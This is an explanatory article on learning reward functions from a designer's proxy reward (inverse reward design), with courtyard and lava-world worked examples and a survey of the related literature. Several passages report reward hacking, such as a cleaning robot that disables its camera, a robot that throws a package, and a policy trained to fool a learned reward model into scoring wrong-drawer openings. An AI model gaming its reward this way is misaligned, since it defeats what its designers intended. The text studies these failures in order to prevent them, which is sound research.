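# Learning reward functions from a designer's examples, and how well they hold up in changed environments

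## Reward functions, and why one that works in one place can fail in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a reward function is the rule for calculating it, such as adding points for reaching the goal and subtracting points for each wasted step. Often an engineer writes this rule by hand, tries it in a few settings, and adjusts the numbers until the agent's behaviour looks right. Alternatively, the engineer demonstrates the task and uses an algorithm to find a reward function that fits the demonstrations. Either way, the rule is based on a few examples, and the agent then operates in settings those examples did not include.

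*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about what its designer wants, and weigh that evidence in light of the settings the designer had in mind. A small example shows why this would be useful.

### A delivery robot as a decision process

The task of a wheeled robot carrying parcels across a courtyard is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. The *states* are the situations the robot can be in, each defined by which square cell of the courtyard it occupies and whether it still has the parcel. The *actions* available at each step are moves north, south, east or west. The *dynamics*, written $T(s'|s,a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. On a dry path, a move east might take the robot one cell east 95 times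 in 100 and leave it in place the other five. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *horizon* fixes how many steps the robot has.

A *policy* gives the probability of every action for each state and time step. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, one sequence of states and actions, written $\xi$ in the literature. The optimal policy is the one with the largest expected sum of rewards. An *environment* is a Markov decision process without its reward function, which leaves the cells, the moves and the dynamics.

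Scoring every state separately would take a very long table, so designers often score *features* instead, which are measured properties of a trajectory. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(\xi; w) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature values and $w$ is the list of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this form, and Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) still use it in *GIFT* for rewards that a seven-jointed arm learns from demonstrations.

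Suppose the courtyard robot's reward has three features: steps on the path (weight −1), steps on the grass (weight −2) and parcel delivered (weight +20). Ignoring slips, a detour of 7 path cells scores 20 − 7 = 13 and a shortcut over 4 grass cells scores 20 − 8 = 12, so the robot keeps to the path. With a grass weight of −1.5, the shortcut would score 14 and the robot would take it. Any grass penalty above 1.75 per cell keeps the robot on the path, so the designer would see no difference in this courtyard between weights of −2 and −200.

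### The reward design problem

Reinforcement learning theory mostly takes the reward as given. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposes a way to compare reward functions, using a fitness function that scores an agent's whole history and a distribution of environments. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness across those environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

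In one experiment, researchers simulated a creature in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The creature's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The penalty had to be small, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the creature did not eat often enough.

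The agent in that experiment has to find the food and the water by trial and error, and a well-chosen reward makes up for some of its limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis pursue the same idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the framework but attribute the weakness to the designer instead. She has a *true reward* in mind, the scoring that would capture what she wants, but she never writes it down in full. Instead she writes a *proxy reward*, chosen so that a particular kind of agent in a particular *training environment* will behave in ways that score well under the true reward. The rest of this literature uses this version of the reward design problem. The training environments together make up the proxy's intended context. A *test environment* is one the agent meets later, and it may differ from the training environments.

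The usual measure of the damage is *regret*. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\theta$ as

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected total of true reward. In words, it is how far the policy falls short of the best one available. Say the courtyard has a newly seeded lawn, and the true weight on grass is −200 where the designer wrote −2. In the first courtyard the robot takes the path anyway and its regret is zero. Now send it to a second courtyard, where the shortcut crosses 3 grass cells and the detour takes 12 path cells. By the proxy the shortcut wins, 14 to 8. By the true reward it scores −580 against 8, a regret of 588. No amount of testing in the first courtyard would have exposed the mistake.

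Computing regret requires knowing the true reward, which nobody does in ordinary life, so experimenters choose one themselves. In the user study from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), participants saw the behaviour that a hidden reward produced and tried to write a reward that would reproduce it. The experimenters then measured regret on 100 new grid worlds. Participants did not have to decide what they wanted, though, which is a good part of the difficulty for a real designer.

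### Three ways an environment can change

The lawn caused harm because a reward weight that had not been tested in the first courtyard mattered in the second. Several kinds of change in an environment can make an untested weight matter.

A reward function can fail when a robot meets something its designer did not anticipate. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target, trains its terrain detector on grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours dirt. When deployed, the robot meets lava. The detector has no category for lava and its output is meaningless, so the reward for those cells is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. Alice would have penalised lava heavily if she had thought of it, but her training environment had none, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there.

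*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *negative side effect* for harm an agent does to things its reward leaves out. A reward that covers only the task in effect gives no weight to anything else. In the paper's example, a robot knocks over a vase because it stands between the robot and the place where a box has to go. The vase may always have been there, but the designer left it out of the reward, and such omissions tend to come to light in unfamiliar surroundings.

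A reward function can also fail when two signals that agreed in one environment disagree in another. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. Normally this means the office is clean, but the robot would also see no mess if it disabled its own camera. They call this *reward hacking*, where an agent finds an easy way to score well on the written reward that defeats its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it with two terrain sensors. In the training environment, both identify grass, dirt and target correctly, so it makes no difference which one the reward relies on. In the test environment, lava produces the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot whose reward relies on the first sensor heads for the lava.

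*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above another that is strictly better under the true reward. The grass weight of −2 was hackable in this sense even in the first courtyard, since it scores the shortcut at 12 and a needless 15-cell detour along the path at 5, while the true reward scores them at −780 and 5. The robot did no harm there only because another route scored even higher than the shortcut under the proxy. The definition therefore covers many proxies that never cause trouble, and whether one does depends on which policies score highest under it in a given environment.

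Finally, the dynamics can change, so that the same action has a different effect. Suppose the courtyard has a pond, with a 7-cell route along its bank and an 11-cell route around the back. The designer assigns falling in a weight of −5, more or less at random, because in dry weather the robot never falls in. Then the path ices over, which leaves the map and the features unchanged but gives the bank route a one-in-five chance of a slide into the water. The expected penalty for falling in is now 1 point and the shorter route saves 4, so the robot takes the bank. If the true weight is −100, the expected penalty is 20 points and the robot should go around the back.

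Ratner and colleagues mention a car whose designer wrote the reward with clear weather in mind and never specified that it should slow down on a wet road. They present this as a gap in the reward. The gap becomes dangerous because a wet road changes how the car responds to braking. Changed dynamics also cause problems for rewards learned from demonstrations, because some additions to a reward (potential shaping) don't change the best behaviour under one set of dynamics but can change it under another.

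### What a designer can offer as an example

People can tell a robot what they want in more ways than by writing reward weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that in nearly all of these ways, a person chooses from a set of options, roughly according to how well each serves the reward they intend, and so reveals something about that reward. Switching a robot off is one such choice, because the person could have let it continue.

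Designers most commonly tune a single reward on a chosen set of environments. Ratner and colleagues describe this as tedious, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment can break it in another. Using a language model to design the reward does not remove the problem. *RDA* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should push a package gently to a target. With a human-designed reward, the robot reached the package but got no further. With a reward from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises the reward code, the robot delivered the package by throwing it.

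Ratner and colleagues propose designing a separate reward for each environment. The designer then has to get the trade-offs right in only one environment at a time, and an algorithm infers a common reward that could underlie all the separate ones.

A designer can demonstrate a task instead of writing a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, but several rewards usually would. Amin and colleagues give the example of a person who steers a coffee cup clear of a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "keep liquids away from things that water would ruin". These two rewards call for different behaviour when the robot carries a book over a laptop or a glass of water over a phone. Amin and colleagues also point out that a learned reward can give arbitrary values to objects that were absent from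 the demonstrations, which is the same problem as the lava in Alice's example.

The designer can also supply a picture or a video of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained an image classifier on photographs of finished tasks, such as a book on a shelf, and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. A robot can exploit such a classifier by finding views outside the training pictures that the classifier wrongly labels as success. To correct these errors, they had the robot show a person the highest-scoring images and ask whether each was a success. For each training run, 25 to 75 such questions and one to four hours of practice on a real robot were enough.

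The idea is now applied at a far larger scale. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, and it scores a video against a written instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used that model to train a robot policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, then tested it on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each training method. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but openings of the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. When they trained instead on the simulator's own record of task completion, the robot succeeded in 20.0% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%. The interval on the difference in wrong-drawer rates is wide, roughly 4 to 25 points, but the simulated runs show a difference in the same direction.

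This complicates the idea that reward hacking comes from a change of environment, because the drawers were the same throughout. The untrained policy already opened the wrong drawer now and then, the reward model scored those attempts well above ordinary failures, and training made them more frequent. Even in the training environment, then, an attempt could look like progress without doing the task. Interpreting a reward in its intended context cannot do much about this kind of error, because that context includes the misleading cases.

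### When the reward is right and the agent still goes wrong

If the reward is wrong, an agent will misbehave even if it maximises that reward perfectly. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue a similar goal instead of the intended one because the training environments rarely distinguish the two.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this with a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese, in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Under standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless around 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With methods that seek out the mazes with the highest regret, 1% was enough for it to learn to go to the cheese. The researchers assume that the reward is reliable in those rare mazes, but concede that in practice it may not be. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding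 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that the goals such agents pursue outside training are largely predictable. Across 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes, a simple ranking of objects predicted which of two the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairings, and shape generally mattered more than colour.

### The question

How much these failures matter depends on how much damage they do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most recorded cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective afterwards. They prove, however, that when very capable agents pursue a fixed objective, the result under certain conditions tends to be catastrophe. Repair can be unsatisfactory even when the agent is not superintelligent, since Alice can add lava to her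 reward only after she has lost a robot to it.

An agent that treated the designer's reward as evidence of what she wanted could in principle do better the first time. It could account for the fact that she wrote the reward for grass and dirt, where one that penalised lava would have looked just as good to her, so its score for lava can't be trusted. The question is whether interpreting a designer's examples in their intended context makes behaviour more robust. Robust has to mean low regret in test environments, not just few accidents, because a delivery robot that never leaves its dock has no accidents but delivers nothing.

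## Inferring the intended reward from the designed one

Alice picked her reward because it made the robot behave well on grass and dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalise this by assuming that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward the better its resulting behaviour in the training environment scores under her true reward. Given the proxy and a description of the training environment, a robot can then infer which true rewards would have made her choice sensible.

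### What the robot has to know

The robot starts with the proxy's weights, $\tilde w$, and a complete description of the training environment, $M$. It also needs the set of other proxies the designer could have written and an *agent model*, which predicts what a robot would do in $M$ under any of them. It uses these to infer the true weights, $w^*$.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the original method, notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of possible proxies. For example, Alice's software might let her put weights only on grass and dirt, though she also cares about lava. The robot can still consider true rewards that she could not specify.

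Someone who tuned the courtyard robot by watching it outdoors would have to supply a lot of information: a map of the courtyard good enough for a computer to plan routes in, and a list of the rewards she might have tried.

### A model of how designers choose

The agent model in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version is

$$\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, M) \propto \exp\left(\tilde w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right)$$

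A trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. In the courtyard, where the proxy gave 13 to the path and 12 to the shortcut, a robot choosing between those two routes would take the path 73% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses the same rule to describe how people choose. The rule is called *maximum entropy* because it spreads probability as widely as possible for a given average of the features.

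The designer judges the resulting behaviour by her true reward, and she is good at picking proxies without being perfect:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, M)\right]\right)$$

The expression inside the square brackets is the true reward of a trajectory, and the expectation averages it over the trajectories the robot might take. Because the reward is linear, that average equals $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi$, where $\tilde\phi$ is the list of average feature values the proxy produces in $M$. The proxy affects the formula only through $\tilde\phi$, so two proxies with quite different weights are equally likely if they produce the same behaviour in training.

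The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer picks good proxies. At zero she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks one of the best available. Jeon and colleagues derive a formula of this form for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower $\beta$. Since $\beta$ and $w^*$ appear only as a product, doubling every true weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value such as $\beta = 1$ is meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed.

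The model treats a designer's mistakes as random slips. Real designers may have habits, and a wrong model of them can mislead the inference.

### Working backwards

Bayes' rule turns the designer model into a statement about the true reward. For each candidate list of true weights $w$,

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi')\, d\tilde w'$$

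$P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the candidate before the robot sees the proxy. The left-hand side is the posterior. The *normalising constant* $\tilde Z(w)$ sums, over every proxy $\tilde w'$ the designer could have written, how well that proxy would have served her if $w$ were her true reward. The term $\tilde\phi'$ is the average feature list that $\tilde w'$ produces.

In a small example, the features count cells of dirt, grass and lava, in that order. The training environment offers two routes to the target. Route A crosses four cells of dirt, so its features are (4, 0, 0). Route B crosses one cell of dirt and two of grass, so its features are (1, 2, 0). The designer writes a proxy reward with weights (−1, −3, 0). A scores −4 and B scores −7, so the robot takes A.

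For simplicity, suppose the robot always takes its best route, half of the available proxies lead to A and half to B, and $\beta = 1$. The robot starts with three equally likely candidates for the true reward.

| Candidate true weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Score of A | Score of B | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ = (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.438 |
| $w_2$ = (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.438 |
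| $w_3$ = (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −3 | 0.269 | 0.124 |

Suppose $w_1$ is the true reward. Proxies that send the robot along A are worth −4 to the designer and those that send it along B are worth −7, so she picks one from the A half with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-7}) = 0.953$. The same calculation for $w_3$ gives 0.269, because a designer who minded grass no more than dirt would have preferred B. Strictly, the likelihood is the probability of the one proxy she wrote, which is smaller than that of the whole A half, but the correction divides all three figures by the same number and so doesn't change the posteriors. With equal priors, each posterior is the likelihood divided by the sum of the three.

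The robot has learned something about grass, since the probability of $w_3$ has dropped from a third to about an eighth. It has learned nothing about lava, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ only in the lava weight and no training route crossed lava, so both give every training route the same reward.

Changing $\beta$ changes how much the robot learns about grass. At $\beta = 5$ the posterior of $w_3$ falls to 0.3%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it stays at 29%. At both values $w_1$ and $w_2$ stay exactly tied. Jeon and colleagues describe the limit of a perfectly reliable person, where a choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward. In this example the constraint is that A must score at least as well as B, which works out as

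$$3\,w_{\text{dirt}} - 2\,w_{\text{grass}} \ge 0$$

$w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy the inequality, but $w_3$ does not. Lava does not appear in it, so even complete confidence in the designer would not determine lava's weight.

### How little the designer's own numbers count for

The designer specified the weights (−1, −3, 0), but the posterior assigns them no higher probability than $w_2$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the robot to treat two rewards as equally likely if they would produce the same behaviour in the training environment, whichever one it received.

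The drawback is that the method ignores any weight that doesn't affect the robot's route in training, even if the designer chose it deliberately. Suppose she had thought of lava and given it a weight of −10, although her training map had none. That proxy also sends the robot along A, so the posterior would be the same as before, and the robot would be no surer that lava is bad. To convey the warning, she would have to add a map with lava to the training environments, so that the weight affected the robot's route.

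In the courtyard, the designer wrote −2 for grass where the true weight was −200. Suppose the robot compares only the path and the shortcut, and half the proxies lead to each. A true weight of −2 then has likelihood 0.731, because the path scores only one point more than the shortcut. A true weight of −200 has a likelihood of almost 1, because the path scores 793 points more and even a careless designer would make sure the robot took it. The inference therefore slightly favours −200, by a factor of about 1.4. In general, the model favours true rewards under which the training behaviour mattered a lot to the designer.

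The robot's conclusion about lava depends on its prior. In the worked example, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equally likely under the posterior because they were equally likely under the prior. If the prior had made $w_1$ 99 times as likely as $w_2$, the posterior would have too, and the robot would be nearly certain that lava is harmless.

A NIPS reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) asked what to do about the prior, while granting that there is no universal answer. The published formula includes the prior, $P(w)$, but the paper doesn't explain how to choose it. I think this is the weakest part of the model, because the prior almost entirely determines what the method infers about the features it is supposed to be careful about.

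### The normalising constant and its cost

All three candidates in the worked example score route A at −4, so the numerator is $e^{-4}$ for each of them. Without the constant in the denominator, the posterior would have stayed at a third each. The constant compares route A with the alternatives available to the designer. It also prevents a reward from gaining likelihood just by giving high scores to every route. A candidate that gave the robot a point for every cell of dirt or grass would score A at +4, and without the constant it would be 2,981 times as likely as $w_1$. With the constant, its likelihood is 0.731, below that of $w_1$, because route B scores nearly as well under that reward.

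$\tilde Z(w)$ is hard to compute because there are so many possible proxies. A designer choosing among five possible values for each of ten weights has 9,765,625 proxies to choose from. To evaluate $\tilde Z(w)$ for a single candidate, the robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find the behaviour it would have produced. The robot can reuse these solutions for the next candidate, but if the weights are continuous, there are infinitely many proxies.

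The reviewer who brought up the prior also thought the integral ran over the wrong set, expecting the denominator of Bayes' rule, which sums over all candidate true rewards. The model has both that sum and one over proxies. The sum over true rewards is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the robot compares two of them, but the sum over proxies varies by candidate and has to stay. Statisticians call a model with both sums *doubly intractable*. The reviewer raised the paper's score after this clarification.

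The posterior also depends on which proxies are assumed to have been available. If nine in ten of them had led to route A, instead of half as in the example, the posterior would be 0.361, 0.361 and 0.279. The robot would have learned much less about grass, since even a designer who didn't care about it would probably have ended up with A. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has written out the choice set, the robot may get it wrong and so draw poorer conclusions about the reward.

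### Sampling the proxies

The more direct of two shortcuts replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample of $N$ of them. The robot plans under each sampled proxy and records the resulting features $\phi_i$. It then adds one more term for the candidate $w$ itself, using the features $\phi_w$ of the behaviour that is best under $w$:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i)$$

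Copies of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues differ in the first term. At least one prints it as $w \cdot \phi_w$, without the exponential or $\beta$. Another uses the form above, as does Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The worked example shows that the version without the exponential must be a misprint. For $w_1$ and a sample of two proxies, one for each route, the sum is $e^{-4} + e^{-7}$, about 0.019. Adding the plain term, −4, makes the constant negative, which gives a negative probability. Adding $e^{-4}$ instead gives a constant of 0.0375 and three posteriors of 0.431, 0.431 and 0.137, close to the exact values.

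Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that including the candidate's own term helped in practice, and the thesis suggests why. The largest term in a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum fairly well, and by definition no behaviour scores higher under $w$ than the one that is best for $w$. The term matters most when the sample is unlucky. If both sampled proxies led to route A, the sum without this term would not reflect that a designer with weights $w_3$ could do better than A, and all three candidates would tie. Including the term lowers the probability of $w_3$ to 0.241 and raises the other two to 0.379.

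Another reviewer asked how much computation the approximations need, and Hadfield-Menell answers this for the present approximation in the thesis. The robot computes the sampled features once and stores them, so each new candidate needs one planning run, to compute $\phi_w$. This is feasible wherever inverse reinforcement learning already runs efficiently, which in practice has meant small problems.

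### Treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations

The other shortcut compares the robot's behaviour with all possible trajectories and leaves the other proxies out altogether:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\left(\int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}}$$

This is the formula for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applied to simulated demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy and records the average features of that behavior. It then infers a reward as though a person had given $\beta$ demonstrations with those features. $\beta$, which previously represented the designer's reliability, now represents the number of simulated demonstrations.

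Most problems have far more trajectories than proxies. A robot with four moves and 20 steps has about a trillion sequences of moves. But in a small grid with known dynamics, a program can compute the integral by working backwards from the last step, without listing the sequences, in roughly the time of one planning run.

In the worked example, the demonstration shortcut gives exactly the right answer at $\beta = 1$, because the two routes are the only trajectories and equal shares of the proxies lead to each. At $\beta = 5$, the designer model gives $w_3$ a probability of 0.33%, while the shortcut gives it 0.09%, because five separate demonstrations of A are stronger evidence against $w_3$ than one careful choice of proxy.

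They can also differ at $\beta = 1$ when the map contains trajectories that no sensible proxy would produce. For example, a route C might cross three cells of dirt and one of grass. Whatever penalties the designer puts on dirt and grass, either A or B scores at least as well as C, so a robot that takes its best route never chooses C, and C has no effect in the designer model. The demonstration version treats C as a route the person could have shown but chose not to, which lowers $w_3$ from 0.124 to 0.112. That error is small, but it could be larger on a real map, which has many routes like C.

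A third reviewer asked whether the method needed the maximum-entropy assumption, given that a designer's reward already narrows down the possibilities. The worked example did not use the assumption in its agent model, because the robot there took its best route. According to the thesis, the agent model can be any mapping from proxies to behaviour, and only the demonstration shortcut requires the assumption. Every version needs some account of how the designer chooses, because the evidence comes from that choice.

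### Why adding the same amount to every route changes nothing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector $\phi_0$ to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. The robot's behaviour stays the same because every trajectory's reward changes by the same amount. In the posterior, the shift multiplies both the numerator and every term of the normalizing constant by $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_0)$, so the factor cancels. The same holds for the demonstration version, and for the sampled constant provided its first term includes both the exponential and $\beta$, which is another reason to think the plain form is a misprint.

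Suppose the robot in the worked example had to cross one cell of lava at the start of either route. The features become (4, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Under $w_2$ the routes now score −14 and −17, still three points apart, and the posterior is unchanged at 0.438, 0.438 and 0.124. So lava can be present in training while its weight remains just as uncertain. The robot can learn about a feature only if the designer's options differ in how much of it they involve.

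Training maps therefore have to make lava a trade-off, for instance by placing a strip of it across the shortest route. Including lava doesn't help if every route easily avoids it or if every route crosses the same amount.

The invariance also means that only differences in reward are informative. Two sampled candidates may give the same difference in reward between two routes but assign very different totals to both, which causes trouble when a planner compares candidates directly.

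### Proxies, demonstrations and utterances

In both inverse reward design and inverse reinforcement learning, several true rewards usually fit the evidence. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the extreme case for demonstrations, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. The designer model handles this case well. In the worked example, a designer with all-zero weights would have no preference between A and B, so the likelihood is 0.5, lower than under $w_1$ and higher than under $w_3$.

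Jeon and colleagues treat a person's input as a choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, each standing for itself, while a proxy reward is a choice among the rewards she could have written, each standing for the behaviour it would produce in the training environment. When someone compares two trajectories, there are only two options, so the normalising constant has two terms. Interpreting a comparison therefore takes much less computation than interpreting a proxy, but each comparison gives less information.

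Demonstrations on robot arms are often closer to proxy rewards than they look. As Hadfield-Menell points out, nobody can directly steer the motors of an arm with seven joints, so people usually specify a series of positions and leave a controller to move the arm between them. These positions are in effect a reward that changes over time, chosen for the behaviour it produces. A proxy also lets a designer ask for behaviour that she could never perform or steer herself.

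Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with *pragmatics*, the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean beyond the literal words. If someone says that some of the apples are red, you will probably conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Recent models of pragmatics start with a literal listener, who takes words at face value. A speaker picks words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons about why the speaker picked them.

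In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker. The literal listener is a robot that maximises the proxy as written, and the pragmatic listener is a robot that infers the true reward from her choice of proxy. The listener in the apples example reads more into the sentence than the words contain, whereas the robot in the lava example reads less into the proxy, because the designer did not choose the zero on lava deliberately.

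Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, apply the idea to language. In their simulations, a speaker helps a listener pick mushrooms. Each patch contains three of nine kinds of mushroom, which makes 84 possible patches. The speaker can give an instruction, naming a mushroom to pick, or a description, assigning one of five values to one of six features, as in "blue is worth −2". The speaker may give a false description if it would get the listener to act well.

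The speaker cares about reward in the current patch and, to a degree set by a horizon $H$, in patches the listener will meet later. At $H = 1$ only the current patch counts, which is the reward design problem with a single known environment. Sumers and colleagues found that speakers with short horizons often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions, which worked for the current patch but generalised poorly. Beyond $H = 2$, speakers used only descriptions. When a pragmatic listener knew the speaker's horizon, its inference was equivalent to inverse reward design, and it gained most over a literal listener when the speaker had considered only the current patch.

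Inverse reward design would ignore the warning from the designer who typed −10 for lava, because it interprets her reward only in the context of the training environment. A listener who allowed for a longer horizon could take the warning seriously. But when the speaker had only the current patch in mind, a listener who assumed a longer horizon did worse than one who took the words literally. Inferring the horizon together with the reward, starting from equal probabilities on six values between 1 and 10, avoided that loss but led to more cautious conclusions.

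The speakers and listeners were all simulated. The speakers followed the same model that the listeners inverted, so the results show how well the inference can work when its model of the speaker is correct except for the horizon. Sumers and colleagues call for tests against human behaviour.

### Limits of the model, and attempts to go further

The formulas above need linear rewards, and the weighted sum has to be able to express what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as colours, with red, green and blue values as the features. In their grid world grass is green, lava is red and the target is yellow. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so the reward for a pure yellow cell equals the reward for pure red plus the reward for pure green. If lava and grass both have negative rewards, the target's reward must be lower than either.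 No choice of weights avoids this, so more evidence from the designer would not help.

More generally, the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. Removing $w_2$ from the worked example changes the posterior to 0.78 for $w_1$ and 0.22 for $w_3$, both of which give lava a weight of zero. The robot would then be certain that lava is harmless, although the evidence has nothing to do with lava. Nothing in the calculation would look wrong, because the remaining candidates explain the proxy well.

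The third limit is that the inference requires planning, which is slow. One reviewer, while recommending acceptance, described the test problems as toys and wanted to see a real one with a reward obtained from a person. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed using approximate planners or agents that learn to adapt quickly to speed up the process. Four years later, Hadfield-Menell still listed using learning to reduce the computation as future work. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) also lists planning during inference and simplified assumptions about rewards and environments as obstacles. Ratner and colleagues reuse the designer model for their separate rewards, and their method still requires planning during inference.

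Inverse reinforcement learning has moved further beyond linear rewards than inverse reward design has. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts that early methods relied on linear combinations of features. Later ones use neural networks, which can represent far more complicated rewards. Since the demonstration shortcut already turns inverse reward design into inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design may be able to borrow these methods, though perhaps not directly.

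But Jeon and colleagues observe that many of the scalable methods return a single best-fitting reward, because computing the full posterior is often intractable. A single reward is not enough here. In the worked example, $w_1$ and $w_2$ fit equally well, so a method that returned only one would arbitrarily set the lava weight to 0 or −10, and the robot would have no record that the evidence allowed both. A scaled-up version would have to represent the alternatives, for example with several networks whose outputs match in training and differ elsewhere.

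Recent work still uses linear rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a task description, identifies the outcomes that matter, selects a small set of reward terms, and then fits linear weights by asking a person which of two options they prefer. Each answer rules out some weights and leaves a region consistent with all the answers so far. This resembles the hard-constraint version of the posterior, and it avoids the sum over proxies because each question has only two answers. It also has the same limitation, because if none of the answers depends on lava, the range of possible lava weights stays as wide as it was at the start.

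## Acting on an uncertain reward, and the Lavaland experiments

Inverse reward design gives the robot a probability for each candidate reward, but the robot still has to choose one route. Suppose the robot from the worked example enters a test environment with two routes to the target. Route C crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, so its features are (2, 0, 1). Route D avoids the lava by crossing seven cells of dirt, so its features are (7, 0, 0). The robot could score each route by the proxy as written, by the average of the three candidates, or by whichever candidate gives that route its lowest score.

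| Scoring rule | Score of C | Score of D | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy as written | −2 | −7 | C |
| Average over the posterior | −6.38 | −7 | C |
| Worst candidate | −12 | −7 | D |

The proxy gives lava a weight of zero, so C scores highest by a wide margin. Averaging over the posterior adds a lava penalty, but only $w_2$ penalises lava, and its posterior probability of 0.438 brings the average lava weight to −4.38. That is too small to justify crossing five extra cells of dirt, so the robot still drives into the lava, even though the inference correctly left the lava weight uncertain.

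Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over the candidates is the same as maximising a single reward, their mean, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on its choice. A robot that was certain lava carried a penalty of 4.38 points would behave exactly like this one.

That isn't obviously wrong. With these numbers a mistake loses five points either way, and lava is more likely to be harmless than not, so C is the better bet. The average also reflects how bad lava might be. If $w_2$ gave lava −12 instead of −10, C would average −7.26 and the robot would take D. But the odds on lava come almost entirely from the prior, so a different prior could give a different route.

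The worst-case rule avoids leaning on those odds. The robot draws a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and looks for the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{i}\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

This is a simple form of *risk-averse planning*, which means choosing the plan that does well even under unfavourable candidate reward functions. A candidate's probability matters only because an improbable one may not appear in the sample.

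### Why the worst case needs a reference point

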